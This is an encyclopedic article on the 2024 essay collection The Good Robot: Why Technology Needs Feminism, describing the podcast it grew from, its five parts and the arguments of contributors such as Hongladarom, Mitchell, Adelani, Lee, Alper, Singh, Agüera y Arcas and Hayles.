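# The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism (2024), edited by Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney

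## How the podcast became a book

*The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism* is a collection of 22 short illustrated essays on what would make technology good. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, who study gender and artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Cambridge, edited it, and Bloomsbury Academic published it on 22 February 2024. Nearly all the contributors had been guests on the editors' podcast, also called The Good Robot. Drage and McInerney asked each of them to complete the phrase "Good technology is..." and did not try to settle on one answer. According to The Good Robot's website, the answers range from making AI more inclusive to stepping back from new technologies and leaving social media altogether.

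### The editors and their podcast

Both editors came to AI from the humanities. Drage took a joint doctorate at Bologna and Granada in 2019, according to the University of Cambridge, and is an expert on women's science fiction from 1666 to the present. Before that, she worked in financial technology and co-founded a company that sold Spanish ham online, according to AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2024). McInerney has a doctorate in gender studies and co-leads a project on how AI affects international relations. She previously published as Kerry Mackereth, the name used in the older podcast transcripts. Both are research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge's AI research centre.

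Drage and McInerney started the podcast in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Good Robot*, Drage's page about the show on the Leverhulme Centre's website, describes it as part of the Gender and Technology project, which the centre ran with Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies. The project was meant to use feminist scholarship to give the AI industry practical tools, and to use the industry's approaches to inform gender studies. By the time the book came out, listeners in over 30 countries had downloaded episodes more than 55,000 times, according to *Why technology needs feminism* (2024), an article by Gates Cambridge, a scholarship programme whose scholars include McInerney.

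The hosts build the show around three questions: what is good technology, is it even possible, and how can feminism help people work towards it? According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, they use the "good robot" of the title as a provocation to get guests to ask whose idea of "good" prevails when people talk about technology. When Drage put the three questions to Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, on the podcast, D'Ignazio replied that the first thing to ask about "good" is whose good it is, for whom and by whom.

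The opening question can also be read in two ways, as Drage explained in the episode of The Good Robot she and McInerney recorded about the book. People can answer with a general idea of what good technology does and what its politics are, or name an object, such as the blood glucose monitor that keeps a person with diabetes alive. The phrase that contributors had to complete prompts ideas more than objects. Naming an object quickly raises what the editors call complicity, which means depending on a useful technology while sharing in the harm caused by its production or its owners.

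The editors define feminism broadly. In the launch trailer for The Good Robot, Drage called it "a common sense response" to the killing, violation and discrimination that imbalances of social power still cause, and added that feminism always involves asking questions about power. The editors treat gender as one such imbalance among several, so the podcast also covers racism, colonialism, youth activism and what Buddhism or Christian liberation theology can bring to AI ethics. The hosts also encourage guests to explain what feminism means to them. This openness makes for a varied guest list, but such a wide definition gives a reader little help in telling a feminist answer from any other answer that cares about injustice. Drage and McInerney titled their introduction to the book "Good Technology Is Feminist", completing their own phrase with the term they have left most open.

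### From interview to essay

After about a year of episodes, Drage and McInerney began to think about a book that anybody could pick up, read a few pages of on a lunch break and put down again. They wanted it to be different from *Feminist AI* (2023), a 432-page academic collection they edited with Jude Browne and Stephen Cave for Oxford University Press. McInerney said of the collection, "we love it, but she's dense." Johnson (2025), in a review, found that all of its chapters draw on critical theory, the tradition of scholarship that examines how power works in society, and praised this for holding the collection together.

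Drage and McInerney did not have to search much for contributors. They record episodes in large batches and release them slowly, and nearly everyone in the book was a guest in the first batch. McInerney said they chose these guests partly because they were grateful to them for being generous with their time when the podcast was new and small. She would like to make a second volume with later guests.

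Inviting people out of gratitude is reasonable, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of a field. Drage spoke of older and younger voices from across industries, including campaigners, artists and people fired by big technology companies. *The Good Robot* does include such people, but going by the affiliations in its contents list, 18 of the 24 authors work at universities, and more than half of the 24 are in the United States or Canada. Two work for companies that develop AI, Google and Hugging Face.

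Each author turned one idea from their podcast episode into an essay of about 2,000 words, with a title that had to begin with "Good technology". Sixteen of the 22 titles continue with "is", and the rest use another verb, such as "challenges power" or "needs good stories". Magazine writing partly inspired the form. Anne Anlin Cheng of Princeton University had published essays in *The Nation* and the *LA Review of Books* that "partially inspired this book", according to the abstract of her own eight-page contribution, *Good technology is/not Asian women* (2024).

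The editing then took a year, and Drage says she acted as a thesaurus. She took out every "ology", replacing "ontology" with "forms of being" and "epistemology" with "forms of knowing". She believes that every good idea can be put simply as well as in complex terms. She was thinking particularly of Rosi Braidotti and N. Katherine Hayles, two theorists whose work many readers find hard, and perhaps of Jack Halberstam and Cheng as well. She promised that their essays in the book are the easiest things by them that anyone will read.

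Her belief is open to some doubt. In philosophy, epistemology is the theory of what knowledge is and what justifies a belief. "Forms of knowing" suggests that knowledge comes in several kinds, which is itself a position in that theory. A newcomer can follow the sentence, but a specialist may not be able to tell which claim the author meant. But feminist writers often use the plural "epistemologies" to mean roughly what Drage's phrase means, so the loss among them is probably small.

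The drawings serve the same end. Drage met the illustrator, Sinjin Li, at a science fiction conference at Birkbeck in London. Li read all the essays and drew the ideas that appealed; one image shows the loving relationship with the natural world that Hayles calls "biophilic". The book has 46 black-and-white illustrations, and Li also made the cover. McInerney said she remembers pictures far more easily than quotations and expects some readers do too. The podcast already came with video and full transcripts for similar reasons.

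Bloomsbury published Drage and McInerney's *The Good Robot* under an academic imprint, in the series Theory in the New Humanities. The Japanese library catalogue CiNii lists Braidotti as the series editor. Drage had written her doctorate on Braidotti and could hardly believe that Braidotti wanted the book for the series. Booksellers list the 224-page hardback for college and university readers, and McInerney also thought it would especially suit students. Drage hoped to reach a wider public. When she found a copy in the gender studies section of a Waterstones bookshop, she moved it to the "smart thinking" table, where more people would see it.

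### The five parts

The editors sorted the essays into five parts, each for a different sense in which technology, or people's dealings with it, might be good.

| Part | What it groups | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Good Relations | How to live well with technology and with one another | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jason Edward Lewis, N. Katherine Hayles, Rosi Braidotti, Sneha Revanur |
| Good Systems | Infrastructure, legislation and changes in the industry | Margaret Mitchell, Soraj Hongladarom, Jennifer Lee, David Adelani |
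| Good Designs | Properties of a technology itself | Os Keyes, Ranjit Singh, Meryl Alper, Priya Goswami, hannah holtzclaw with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun |
| Good Visions | The stories that people need to tell about technology | Neda Atanasoski with Felicity Amaya Schaeffer, Anne Anlin Cheng, Michele Elam, Kanta Dihal |
| Good Rebellions | Change from outside, by people who doubt the projects on offer | Catherine D'Ignazio, Frances Negrón-Muntaner, Kate Chandler, Jack Halberstam |

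McInerney described four of these parts in the episode about the book, but not Good Designs. The titles in that part name things a designer could aim for, such as being accessible or slow to scale, or having an "emergency exit door". She called Good Relations the more philosophical part, which fits Braidotti and Hayles, but it also includes the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas and Revanur, the president of the campaign group Encode Justice.

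The order of the parts reflects an interest in how change happens. McInerney said that change can come slowly from within an industry or quickly from outside it, and she liked that the last part is about what the more radical kind might look like. She hoped the order would connect thinkers who all want better technology but pursue it in very different ways.

### One contributor, spoken and written

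Hongladarom's interview is a good example of how a podcast conversation became part of the book. The hosts spoke to Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, for The Good Robot's *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022). He began by explaining that Thai has two words for "good". One describes a car that runs well and does not break down, and the other is closer to "ethical". He pointed out that Plato and Aristotle treated the two senses as connected, as does Buddhism.

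The conversation then turned to Buddhist ethics, which stresses compassion and the interdependence of all things, and Mackereth asked whether engineers could turn its principles into rules for a machine. Hongladarom conceded that a Buddhist code of conduct for AI would not look very different from the guidelines that the European Union and other Western institutions had already written, which covered privacy, transparency and accountability. He thought Buddhism would give such codes more substance by paying more attention to inclusiveness and inequality. He mentioned a Thai company that was developing facial recognition, and the danger that the technology would shift power from citizens to the state.

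His essay, "Good Technology Is Possible – But There Are Conditions", takes a different approach, judging by the summary that the A+ Alliance published as *Soraj Hongladarom Publishes in "The Good Robot"*. It compares asking whether good technology is possible to asking whether good politicians are possible. A democratic society needs politicians, so good ones must be possible, and the question becomes how to make them accountable to the people. The same holds for technology, which can be good under three conditions. It must bring real and lasting benefits to people and the environment, ethics must be part of its design and of the reason for building it, and there must be a workable ethical theory that makes sense of the first two conditions.

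Neither the politicians nor the three conditions came up in the interview, so McInerney's account of the essays, that each distils one idea from an episode, fits this one only loosely. The first two conditions do look much like the two Thai senses of "good", useful and ethical, and Buddhism could supply the theory that the third condition calls for. But the hosts had asked Hongladarom what good technology looks like and what Buddhism has to say about it, not outright whether it is possible. The essay answers that last question, the podcast's second, in steps that a reader can check. One step is weak, because a society may need politicians badly without that making good ones possible. This would have been harder to notice in conversation, where the hosts would soon have moved on to the next question.

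The interview shows Hongladarom thinking aloud, which a short essay can hardly do. When Mackereth first asked about his best-known phrase, "machine enlightenment", he talked about codes of conduct instead, and he explained the phrase only after Drage had moved on to feminism. He then said that an enlightened machine is an absurd idea if taken literally, at least for now. He thought it made sense as a goal, because Buddhists also order their conduct around an enlightenment that they may never reach in a single lifetime, and makers of technology could aim at a perfectly good machine in the same way. The A+ Alliance's summary is too short to show whether the essay keeps any of this.

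## Essays on making technology better through inclusion, rules and design

Most contributors to Chapters 5 to 14 think technology can be good if the right people shape it under the right rules. Hongladarom makes the most hopeful version of this case by comparing technology to politicians. Voters can accept flawed politicians if they can question them, limit their powers and vote them out. Similarly, a technology that the public could hold to account in these ways would be worth having despite its faults.

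### Testing Hongladarom's conditions

It is odd, then, that his three conditions leave out accountability. The A+ Alliance lists them as benefit, built-in ethics and a workable ethical theory, and a company could decide for itself that it meets all three without being accountable to anyone.

In his interview with The Good Robot, Hongladarom said that the Thai company working on facial recognition knew about the ethical implications of its products, and he could imagine uses with tangible benefits. He still wanted rules that lawmakers could turn into legal mechanisms, strong enough to deter unethical action without crippling innovation. So even a maker with good intentions and a useful product needs someone outside the company who can stop it. That looks like a fourth condition, and it matters more to the comparison with politicians than the other three.

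The condition about ethical theory may also be too strict. Democracies hold politicians to account through courts and elections, though their citizens have never agreed on a moral theory. In *Philosopher Dr. Soraj Hongladarom on Buddhism, Ethics and AI*, a later podcast interview, Hongladarom said that cultures approach some ethical issues differently. These differences would probably not trouble him, since he told Drage and McInerney that religions have much in common and that many paths lead to enlightenment. But if any workable theory is enough, two makers could each satisfy the condition and still disagree about what they may build.

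The benefit condition is also incomplete because it does not specify who must benefit. Much of what the other contributors want is a way to find out who benefits and to give the people who don't some power to change things.

### Data and the people behind it

Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Good Technology Is Inclusive", co-led Google's Ethical AI team with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in 2021, after the two had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of other text. In The Good Robot's *Margaret Mitchell on Large Language Models and Misogyny in Tech* (2022), the interview behind her essay, she said that such a model is too big when its makers cannot document what went into it. Passing this test depends on the makers' records of the training text rather than on the model's size.

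Mitchell complained that companies copy as much of the web as they can and see what happens. She said the resulting data over-represents young white men in the United States and contains a disproportionate amount of hatred aimed at women. One widely used collection of training text draws heavily on Wikipedia, where the entry for "Black history" used to redirect to African American history. This left out Black people in Britain and everywhere else, though many Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The redirect disappeared after Mitchell began using it as an example. She could find the problem only because she knew where to look, which illustrates her point about documentation.

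Mitchell wanted developers to choose their data deliberately and to stop treating the study of data as dull work beneath the people who build models. She was also working on a proposal for central repositories where researchers could use a dataset without downloading it, and people who found themselves in it could ask to be removed. She admitted that these removals would make results harder to reproduce, since the data could change between experiments. Another difficulty is that removing a photograph from a repository does not change a model that has already learned from it.

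Mitchell had spent years trying to change companies from inside and concluded that employees can change only as much as their managers, up to the chief executive, will accept. She had therefore begun advising legislators. But she also warned that legislators understand the technology less well than companies do and may write clumsy rules, so she argued that firms should investigate their own products' risks before someone else steps in. Both points are plausible, and together they mean that outside regulation depends on people like Mitchell being willing to explain the technology to regulators, often after losing the jobs where they learned about it.

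GPT-3 and PaLM, the models she had in mind, are long out of date, but her test applies to their successors as it stands.

Better records would do little for a language that hardly appears in the data. David Adelani, a computer scientist from Nigeria who wrote "Good Technology Is Participatory", described this problem in the Good Robot interview *Datasets for African Languages with David Adelani*. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and Nigeria alone has more than 500. Until shortly before the interview, most researchers who tested their systems on an African language used only Swahili. Others collected text in African languages from social media or Wikipedia without involving anyone who spoke them. Researchers who did involve speakers often paid them badly and left their names off the publications.

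Adelani belongs to Masakhane, a grassroots research network whose isiZulu name means "we build together". At the time it had more than 400 members from 30 African countries. He had wanted to build a dataset in Yoruba, his first language, to train software to recognise the names of people, places and organisations in text. He mentioned it at a weekly meeting, and about 20 people said they wanted the same for their own languages. More than 40 volunteers labelled text for the resulting dataset, MasakhaNER, and the paper describing it has 61 authors.

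A speaker of a West African language who is on the team building a tool will notice if it works for Bantu languages but fails on theirs, and can object before anyone releases it. Adelani thought good technology should improve people's lives without harming any group, and that including those groups in the work was the practical way to achieve this. He also wanted leading laboratories to offer internships and mentoring to African researchers, and entrepreneurs to take African languages seriously as a market.

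Adelani criticised earlier researchers for not compensating native speakers properly, but he acknowledged that Masakhane did not pay its annotators either, though some gave 10 or 20 hours. He kept them motivated with encouragement, help at weekly meetings and the promise of authorship before a conference deadline. Authorship is worth much more to someone who wants a research career than to someone who simply speaks the language well. This kind of participation probably favours people who can afford to volunteer. Masakhane's members were also mostly English speakers, and the network was translating its materials to bring in others.

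Adelani worried in the interview that most African laboratories could not afford graphics processors, the expensive chips that large models usually need. He and his colleagues later took a multilingual model and removed the vocabulary for writing systems that African languages do not use. According to Imperial College London's *Natural Language Processing for Under Resourced African Languages*, this cut the model's size by about half and achieved the best results then available on several African-language datasets. Adelani is now at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, according to Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *David Ifeoluwa Adelani*, and has turned to testing large language models across many languages. Microsoft also has a project on African languages and generative AI, and its publication list includes papers he co-wrote.

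### Who gets to decide

Masakhane's members choose their own projects, but most people encounter a technology only after a company or public agency has chosen it for them. Jennifer Lee discussed this in The Good Robot's *Jennifer Lee on Privacy, Surveillance and Civil Rights* (2021), the interview that became "Good Technology Is Community-Centric". At the time, Lee led technology policy at the Washington state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Asked about good technology, she questioned who has the power to define "good". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York's police used cameras that read number plates, which drivers may not worry about, to record who was attending mosques, and put thousands of innocent people in secret files.

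Lee worried about automated decisions for a related reason. When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, neither that person nor the agency may know why, so there is nothing definite to appeal against. In Arkansas and Idaho, disabled people lost benefits that had let them live on their own. In Michigan, a system wrongly accused people of fraud and withheld their unemployment payments, and some families went bankrupt.

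The standard remedy is consultation, and Lee was scathing about how institutions practise it. They set up a task force or hold a public meeting, ask people to describe painful experiences yet again, and then carry on with a decision they had already made. She proposed asking before the meeting whether the people affected have already said if they want the technology, whether anyone will act on what they said, and whether they can decide whether to have the system or only how it will operate.

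That last question separates Lee's position from ordinary inclusion, because a group that can only comment on the details cannot say no. The ACLU brought local organisations together in the Tech Equity Coalition, which helped persuade King County, home to the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft, to ban its government from acquiring or using facial recognition. After years of public education, members wrote letters, testified at hearings and met lawmakers. The coalition also helped defeat a state privacy bill three years in a row. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supported the bill, which would have stopped people from suing over violations and cities from passing stronger laws. Lee preferred to keep waiting for a good law rather than accept that one.

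These victories show that residents can win even where the technology industry is based. They are weaker evidence of how a divided community should decide. Some residents of a street may want cameras because of burglaries, while their neighbours fear the police more than the burglars. Lee would give priority to the people technology has harmed most and have officials hand over some of their power. That settles some disputes, but people can still disagree about who has suffered most and who may speak for them. Lee later left the ACLU to study law at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Jen Lee*.

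Sneha Revanur, who wrote "Good Technology Is Intergenerational", thought age was one of the things keeping people out of these decisions. In the Good Robot podcast episode *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, recorded while she was still at school, she described reading about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An investigation had found that it was twice as likely to give a high-risk score to Black defendants who did not reoffend. Revanur said that age is the strongest predictor in such tools, so they affect young men of colour most. She wanted developers to build technology that counters existing inequalities, and wanted people without doctorates to be able to join discussions of AI ethics.

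Revanur founded Encode Justice to oppose Proposition 25, a Californian ballot measure that would have expanded the use of risk scores. Voters rejected it by 13 percentage points. The measure would also have abolished cash bail, so its defeat preserved a system that many campaigners against algorithmic bias also dislike. The organisation, now called Encode, began as a youth group but has since broadened. Introducing a 2026 interview with Revanur for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi describes a coalition that includes conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

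### Access in everyday life

Meryl Alper of Northeastern University, who studies how disabled children and their families use technology, contributed the essay "Good Technology Is Accessible, Not Just 'Good Enough'". In The Good Robot's *Meryl Alper on 'Craptions', Assistive Technologies* (2022), she cited automatic captions as an access feature that can make matters worse. Deaf viewers may get nonsensical captions, which deaf activists call "craptions", and have to correct them or make a transcript. Meanwhile, organisations often tell themselves that rough captions are better than none and feel that they have been inclusive.

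Alper's best case concerns a Mexican immigrant family in the United States whose younger daughter did not speak. Her school district supplied an iPad with an app that would talk for her. The family preferred a cheaper Kindle tablet they had bought themselves, with a simple app on which her older sister recorded phrases, so the girl could speak in a voice that sounded like a relative's. Developers had built the early synthetic voices mainly from samples of white men, which mattered to a family choosing how their daughter would sound. Alper criticized the district for seeing only a medical device and a list of communication goals.

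The home-made solution could play back only what the sister had thought to record, whereas an app that generates speech lets a child compose sentences her family never expected. A good device would offer both generated speech and a voice that suits the child, and Alper thought that the school's system had since gained a voice based on that of a Latina girl. If someone had consulted the family first, they would have had no reason to shop for an alternative.

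A well-meant policy can also fail when its planners overlook cost. Alper met a Black mother on a low income whose benefits card gave her cheap entry to museums, and about once a month she could get in free. The museums also ran special mornings for autistic children, but tickets for those cost more than she paid with her card, so the ordinary days were more accessible to her.

These cases imply that certifying a product as accessible once is not enough. Software changes, things break and families differ, so Alper treats access as work that continues for as long as people use the product. She acknowledges that this is hard to budget for. She wants governments to enforce existing disability laws, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, without waiting for individuals to sue. She also wants universities to teach engineers that disabled people have invented technology as well as received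 it. Hearing aids, for instance, are part of the history of smaller batteries.

Alper was also wary of imposing her own judgements. She once suggested to the mother of two autistic children that the technology one of them used to communicate was not really "revolutionary", and that Steve Jobs did not deserve all the thanks. The mother replied that it was revolutionary and that she did thank Jobs. Newer tools have since drawn similar enthusiasm. A programme by the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) presented AI as helping disabled people see, hear and move through the world in "profound new ways". Alper's questions are a good check on such claims, because a tool that describes a room well may still be too expensive for many people who need it.

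Priya Goswami's app, Mumkin, lets survivors of female genital cutting rehearse a conversation with a mother or husband before having the real one. In The Good Robot's *Feminist App Design with Priya Goswami*, the interview behind "Good Technology Needs an Emergency Exit Door", she recalled that contractors routinely offered to collect users' phone numbers and locations and to request camera access, and that she refused. She wanted people to be able to use the app without identifying themselves in any way, but a partner who picked up the phone could then have read everything, so after six months of debate her team settled on a username and password. They also rejected one-click login through Google or Facebook. The extra step put off some users, who suspected that Mumkin was harvesting their data.

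Goswami blamed the defaults of an industry that makes tracking easy, and wanted designers to think of "participants" instead of "users". Sahiyo, the non-profit she co-founded, has a "Quick exit" link at the top of its website. In one striking case reported by The Wire, a woman sent her father articles on the Mumkin app's suggestion and drew him a diagram, and he understood for the first time what had happened to her and apologised. Goswami has since become a Mozilla Fellow, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Priya Goswami*, and studies how digital public infrastructure (shared systems for things like identity and payments) affects rural health workers and day labourers.

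### Growing without losing people

India's Aadhaar is a very large example of such infrastructure. It gives each resident a number tied to biometric data, and people use the number to claim welfare. Ranjit Singh of the Data & Society Research Institute wrote his doctorate on Aadhaar. He adapted his essay, "Good Technology Is Slow (to Scale)", from The Good Robot's interview *Ranjit Singh on India’s Biometric Identification System, Representation and Governance* (2021).

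Singh described what happened when the state of Rajasthan stopped sending pensions by money order and began paying them into bank accounts. Officials had to visit pensioners to confirm that they were alive, but there were far too many to visit. An official with 20 names left at the end of a long day could finish sooner by recording them all as dead, and many living people lost their pensions this way. The database recorded only a yes or no in one column, which didn't show whether anyone had visited.

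Enrolment in Aadhaar also caused problems. The designers limited the compulsory personal details to four, because every extra question excludes people who cannot answer it, but one of the four was gender. Aadhaar was the first Indian identity document to recognise transgender people as a separate category. Because transgender applicants' older papers listed them as male or female, they needed a doctor's certificate until the Supreme Court ruled that they could declare their own gender. Many also struggled to prove their address, since officials expected households to be families and 40 or 50 transgender people might share a house.

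Singh says that such people appear to the system in "low resolution", like a blurred photograph. Others appear in high resolution, which may bring prompt welfare payments or surveillance. An identity card can protect a poor person from police harassment, but the same records can help a government separate immigrants from citizens. Whether more detail is better therefore depends largely on what the government wants the system for.

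As a remedy, Singh proposed that designers should assume errors will happen and build in a way for people to challenge them. He also argued that governments should keep their old procedures running beside the new ones, so that they can go back when something fails. He called this "backward compatibility", a term borrowed from software, where a new version can often still open old files. "Good Technology Invites Response" is by hannah holtzclaw and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, both of Simon Fraser University in Canada.

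The case for speed is worth considering, because delay hurts people too. Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, says in Microsoft's *India's Journey to Digital Transformation* that fewer than 17 per cent of Indians had bank accounts in 2009. In Microsoft's *Public Sector Future* (2023), he recalls that almost everyone had dismissed the project, and that it then gave a billion people an identity in six and a half years. The Center for Global Development reports that Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar, has claimed it saved $9 billion by reducing fraud and waste.

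A poor family without papers would not have welcomed a 20-year wait. But Singh's findings are a reason to treat the savings figure with caution. When an official records a living pensioner as dead, the government spends less, and the accounts may look the same as if it had caught a fraud. Nilekani's total cannot show how much of the savings came from stopping fraud and how much from wrongly cutting off pensioners.

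The two sides may be closer than the essay's title suggests. Singh's remedy allows a government to enrol people quickly, as long as it keeps the old route open until the people the new system missed have had time to complain. This costs money and weakens the argument that the new system will pay for itself. Adelani was delighted by how fast Masakhane could extend a project to new languages. Speakers of each new language took part in the project, whereas Rajasthan's officials had to fit everyone into existing columns.

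Os Keyes, who wrote "Good Technology Is Vulnerable", would go further and avoid systems as large as Aadhaar altogether. In The Good Robot's *Os Keyes on Avoiding Universalism and Silver Bullets in Tech Design*, Keyes, a former industry data scientist, guessed that anything with a billion users serves at least three-quarters of them badly. They wanted funders and designers to support small, local projects that people run together, and to make technology in a way that matches the values it is meant to serve. They conceded that some things need common standards. A national identity number is surely one of them, since a number that only one district recognised would be of little use to someone who had moved away for work.

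Keyes also gave a warning about fairness that is relevant to Mitchell's programme. If campaigners demand facial recognition that works equally well on every face, a company can collect images of many more faces, call this anti-racism, and get credit for fixing the cameras while keeping them in place.

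## Essays on changing the ideas behind technology

Keyes warned about companies that repair a system when they should be asking whether to have it at all. Most of the essays in Good Relations and Good Visions concern an earlier stage, before a system is built, when engineers and funders already have ideas about what intelligence is and who counts as a person. These ideas get into machines through ordinary design choices. Before a machine-learning system can be trained, someone has to decide what is worth scoring, and an engineer has to choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the system's output is from what the engineer wants. Training then adjusts the system to improve that score.

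Jason Edward Lewis, a poet and software designer at Concordia University in Montreal, recalls another speaker's remark at a conference in Greece in The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022). She said that if people in the global South had invented autonomous vehicles, she could not imagine them thinking first of self-driving cars rather than vehicles that carry many people. Fairer data and more consultation might have improved the car, but they would not have led developers to build a bus instead. Profit surely influenced that choice too, but the most important decision, to build a car, was made before anyone could have asked passengers what they thought of it.

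### Intelligence as a shared property

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where his team made most of the AI features on Android phones. In The Good Robot's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on Debunking Myths in Technology* (2022), he said that intelligence belongs to the whole network of social relationships. He compared the usual view, that it resides in a single brain, to crediting art to a lone genius. The terracotta army of China's first emperor expresses an entire culture, and nobody could sensibly name its artist. Even artists who seem unique have absorbed other people's criticism and hidden its influence.

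Agüera y Arcas also objected to the way people in AI talk about evolution. Because they build systems by optimising a score, they tend to picture life as a hard video game against nature, won by the creature with the most offspring. He thinks that much of what survives is not optimal, and gave the peacock's tail as an example. He also argued that a score makes sense only if the game stays the same, as it does in chess, whereas in life the game is made up of the other players. The peacock's tail supports this second point better than the first, because biologists usually explain it by peahens' preference for it.

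On his account, human brains grew over the last 7 million years because people had to predict and understand one another, since nature had not become harder. This involved as much cooperation as competition. He cited the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who argues that humans became emotionally invested in each other because raising a child takes about 13 million calories, more than a mother can provide alone. Counting offspring therefore misses most of what people contribute to the survival of a species, just as counting cells would be a poor way to judge a body.

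This is a good argument against treating evolution as a contest between isolated individuals, but it does not show that individuals lack intelligence. Individuals' brains grew because each person had to understand the others. A safer claim is that people develop and use their intelligence through relationships.

In The Good Robot's episode about the book, Drage said that Agüera y Arcas's essay also takes on the racist and sexist history of intelligence tests. Giving each person a single score rests on the assumption that intelligence sits inside one head and that everyone's can be measured on one scale. According to the description of a later episode, *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, "card-carrying eugenicists" forged the concept of intelligence to arrange society into hierarchies of fitness. Eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and ranking minds gave them an apparently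 scientific way to choose. In his interview, Agüera y Arcas recalled the early 20th-century panic about the poor having more children than the rich, and saw similar thinking coming back.

Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov examined a much-publicised paper claiming that software could tell from a selfie whether someone was gay or straight, with about 90 per cent accuracy as Agüera y Arcas remembered it. They concluded that the software was almost certainly detecting make-up, grooming and camera angle. Straight women generally took their dating photos from above and straight men from below, while gay men and women held the camera level. Agüera y Arcas thought people chose the angle to suit the expected height of the person they hoped to attract.

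An engineer who thinks a face reveals someone's inner nature would see 90 per cent as a success, but one who thinks of a selfie as a message to others would check the camera angle first and would probably expect the software to do badly on passport photos.

His argument about collective harm also has a practical implication that he did not spell out. If the harm done to one community were spread evenly over the population, the total would be the same but the discrimination would be gone. To detect discrimination, a developer therefore needs results for each group, not only the average error across all users.

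Federated learning, which his team invented, fits his ideas less closely. Each phone trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. This lets Google train models without collecting everyone's data, and he offered it as an alternative to surveillance. But the phones still work together to optimise one score.

Language models are a similar case. In a later talk, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Is Human, Not Artificial*, Agüera y Arcas attributes the success of general AI in the 2020s partly to large-scale modelling of human language, which he calls the "DNA" of collective intelligence. He says intelligence comes from modelling other intelligent beings, not from performing optimally at any one task. Yet developers first optimise these models for a single task, predicting the next piece of text. The models succeeded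 because they had so much human conversation and writing to predict. His advice to engineers might then be to think harder about what they optimise, which is less radical than giving up optimisation but easier to follow.

### Technology that cares for living things

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who has written about science and technology for decades, also thinks that cognition is spread across many beings. In the title of her essay, *Good technology is biophilic* (2024), "biophilic" means loving living things. She said in the 2021 Good Robot interview behind the essay that good technology puts human welfare and equity first and is also good for the planet. Her feminism includes this concern for the world beyond humans.

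Hayles separates cognition from consciousness. unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649* lists her five criteria for cognition, which are sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She argues that plants and bacteria meet them, and she counts large language models as cognitive too. In 2021, however, she knew of no AI system that anyone had shown to be conscious. So she could ask designers to respect other forms of cognition without asking them to believe that a plant or a chatbot has feelings.

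Hayles also complained that people speak of AI as if it had no body. Every AI system has one, though it is very unlike a human body. Feminist scholars have shown that men have often prized abstract intellect and looked down on the body, which they associated with women and childbirth. A designer who took the machine's body seriously would treat a data centre's use of electricity and water as part of the design problem from the start. Hayles does not give this example, but it is probably the most direct way to make an AI system more biophilic.

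Hayles recommended designing for values instead of functions, an idea she took from Sarah Spiekermann's book *Ethical IT Innovation*. A company that designs for functions might build a chatbot because it can, and users might try it because it is new, then drop it when it irritates them. Hayles wanted designers to begin by asking what they want to achieve and for whom. She also advised humanities scholars to visit engineers in their laboratories while a design can still be changed. She warned them to expect some of their suggestions to be useless, because they may lack the technical knowledge. In her experience, engineers are happy to have such visitors.

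Hayles addressed the worry that nobody is to blame for a decision shared by many people and machines. She used a distinction between accountability and responsibility from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A dog trained to fight is accountable for biting, in the sense that others may shut it away, but its trainer is responsible. Similarly, people may isolate or dismantle a harmful program, but its designers remain responsible for the limits within which it acted. The distinction is useful to engineers, though Hayles admitted that she could not resolve every case, such as who is responsible for a self-driving car.

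In 2021 Hayles wanted human values to stay "paramount" as people learn to live with other cognisers. When she returned for The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she defined good technology as something that helps people identify with other species and leads them away from putting humans at the centre. She called the relationship between humans, other species and machines "technosymbiosis", and pointed out that in biology symbiosis includes parasites. Neither answer gives designers a test for weighing conflicting interests, such as a bird's against a commuter's.

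The later interview improves on Agüera y Arcas's account of individuals. Hayles said that gut bacteria may influence a person's decisions but that the person still makes them. She thought Western culture had exaggerated the idea of the individual but that abandoning it altogether would contradict the evidence of evolution. In *Good Technology is Earthly* (2024), an essay in the same part of the book, the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti completed the editors' phrase with a related word, "earthly".

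### Machines as relations

Lewis, who is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, starts from traditions that never put humans at the centre. He wrote *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) with the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, the Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite. They write that many Indigenous traditions recognise kinship with animals, plants, wind, rocks and mountains. According to MIT's *Jason Edward Lewis*, they proposed extending these relationships to machines, from programs that run unnoticed on a network to robot dogs and AI.

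Lewis told The Good Robot that the relationships vary a great deal, so this is not a general instruction to be nice to everything. Kite likes to say that for her people all stones can speak, but only some will speak to you. In other traditions, stones are part of the world and nobody forms a relationship with them. Communities also have protocols for who may approach a nonhuman being, how they may do so, and which stories about earlier encounters they should know first. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper*, which came out of meetings that Lewis helped organise, also states that there is no single Indigenous perspective.

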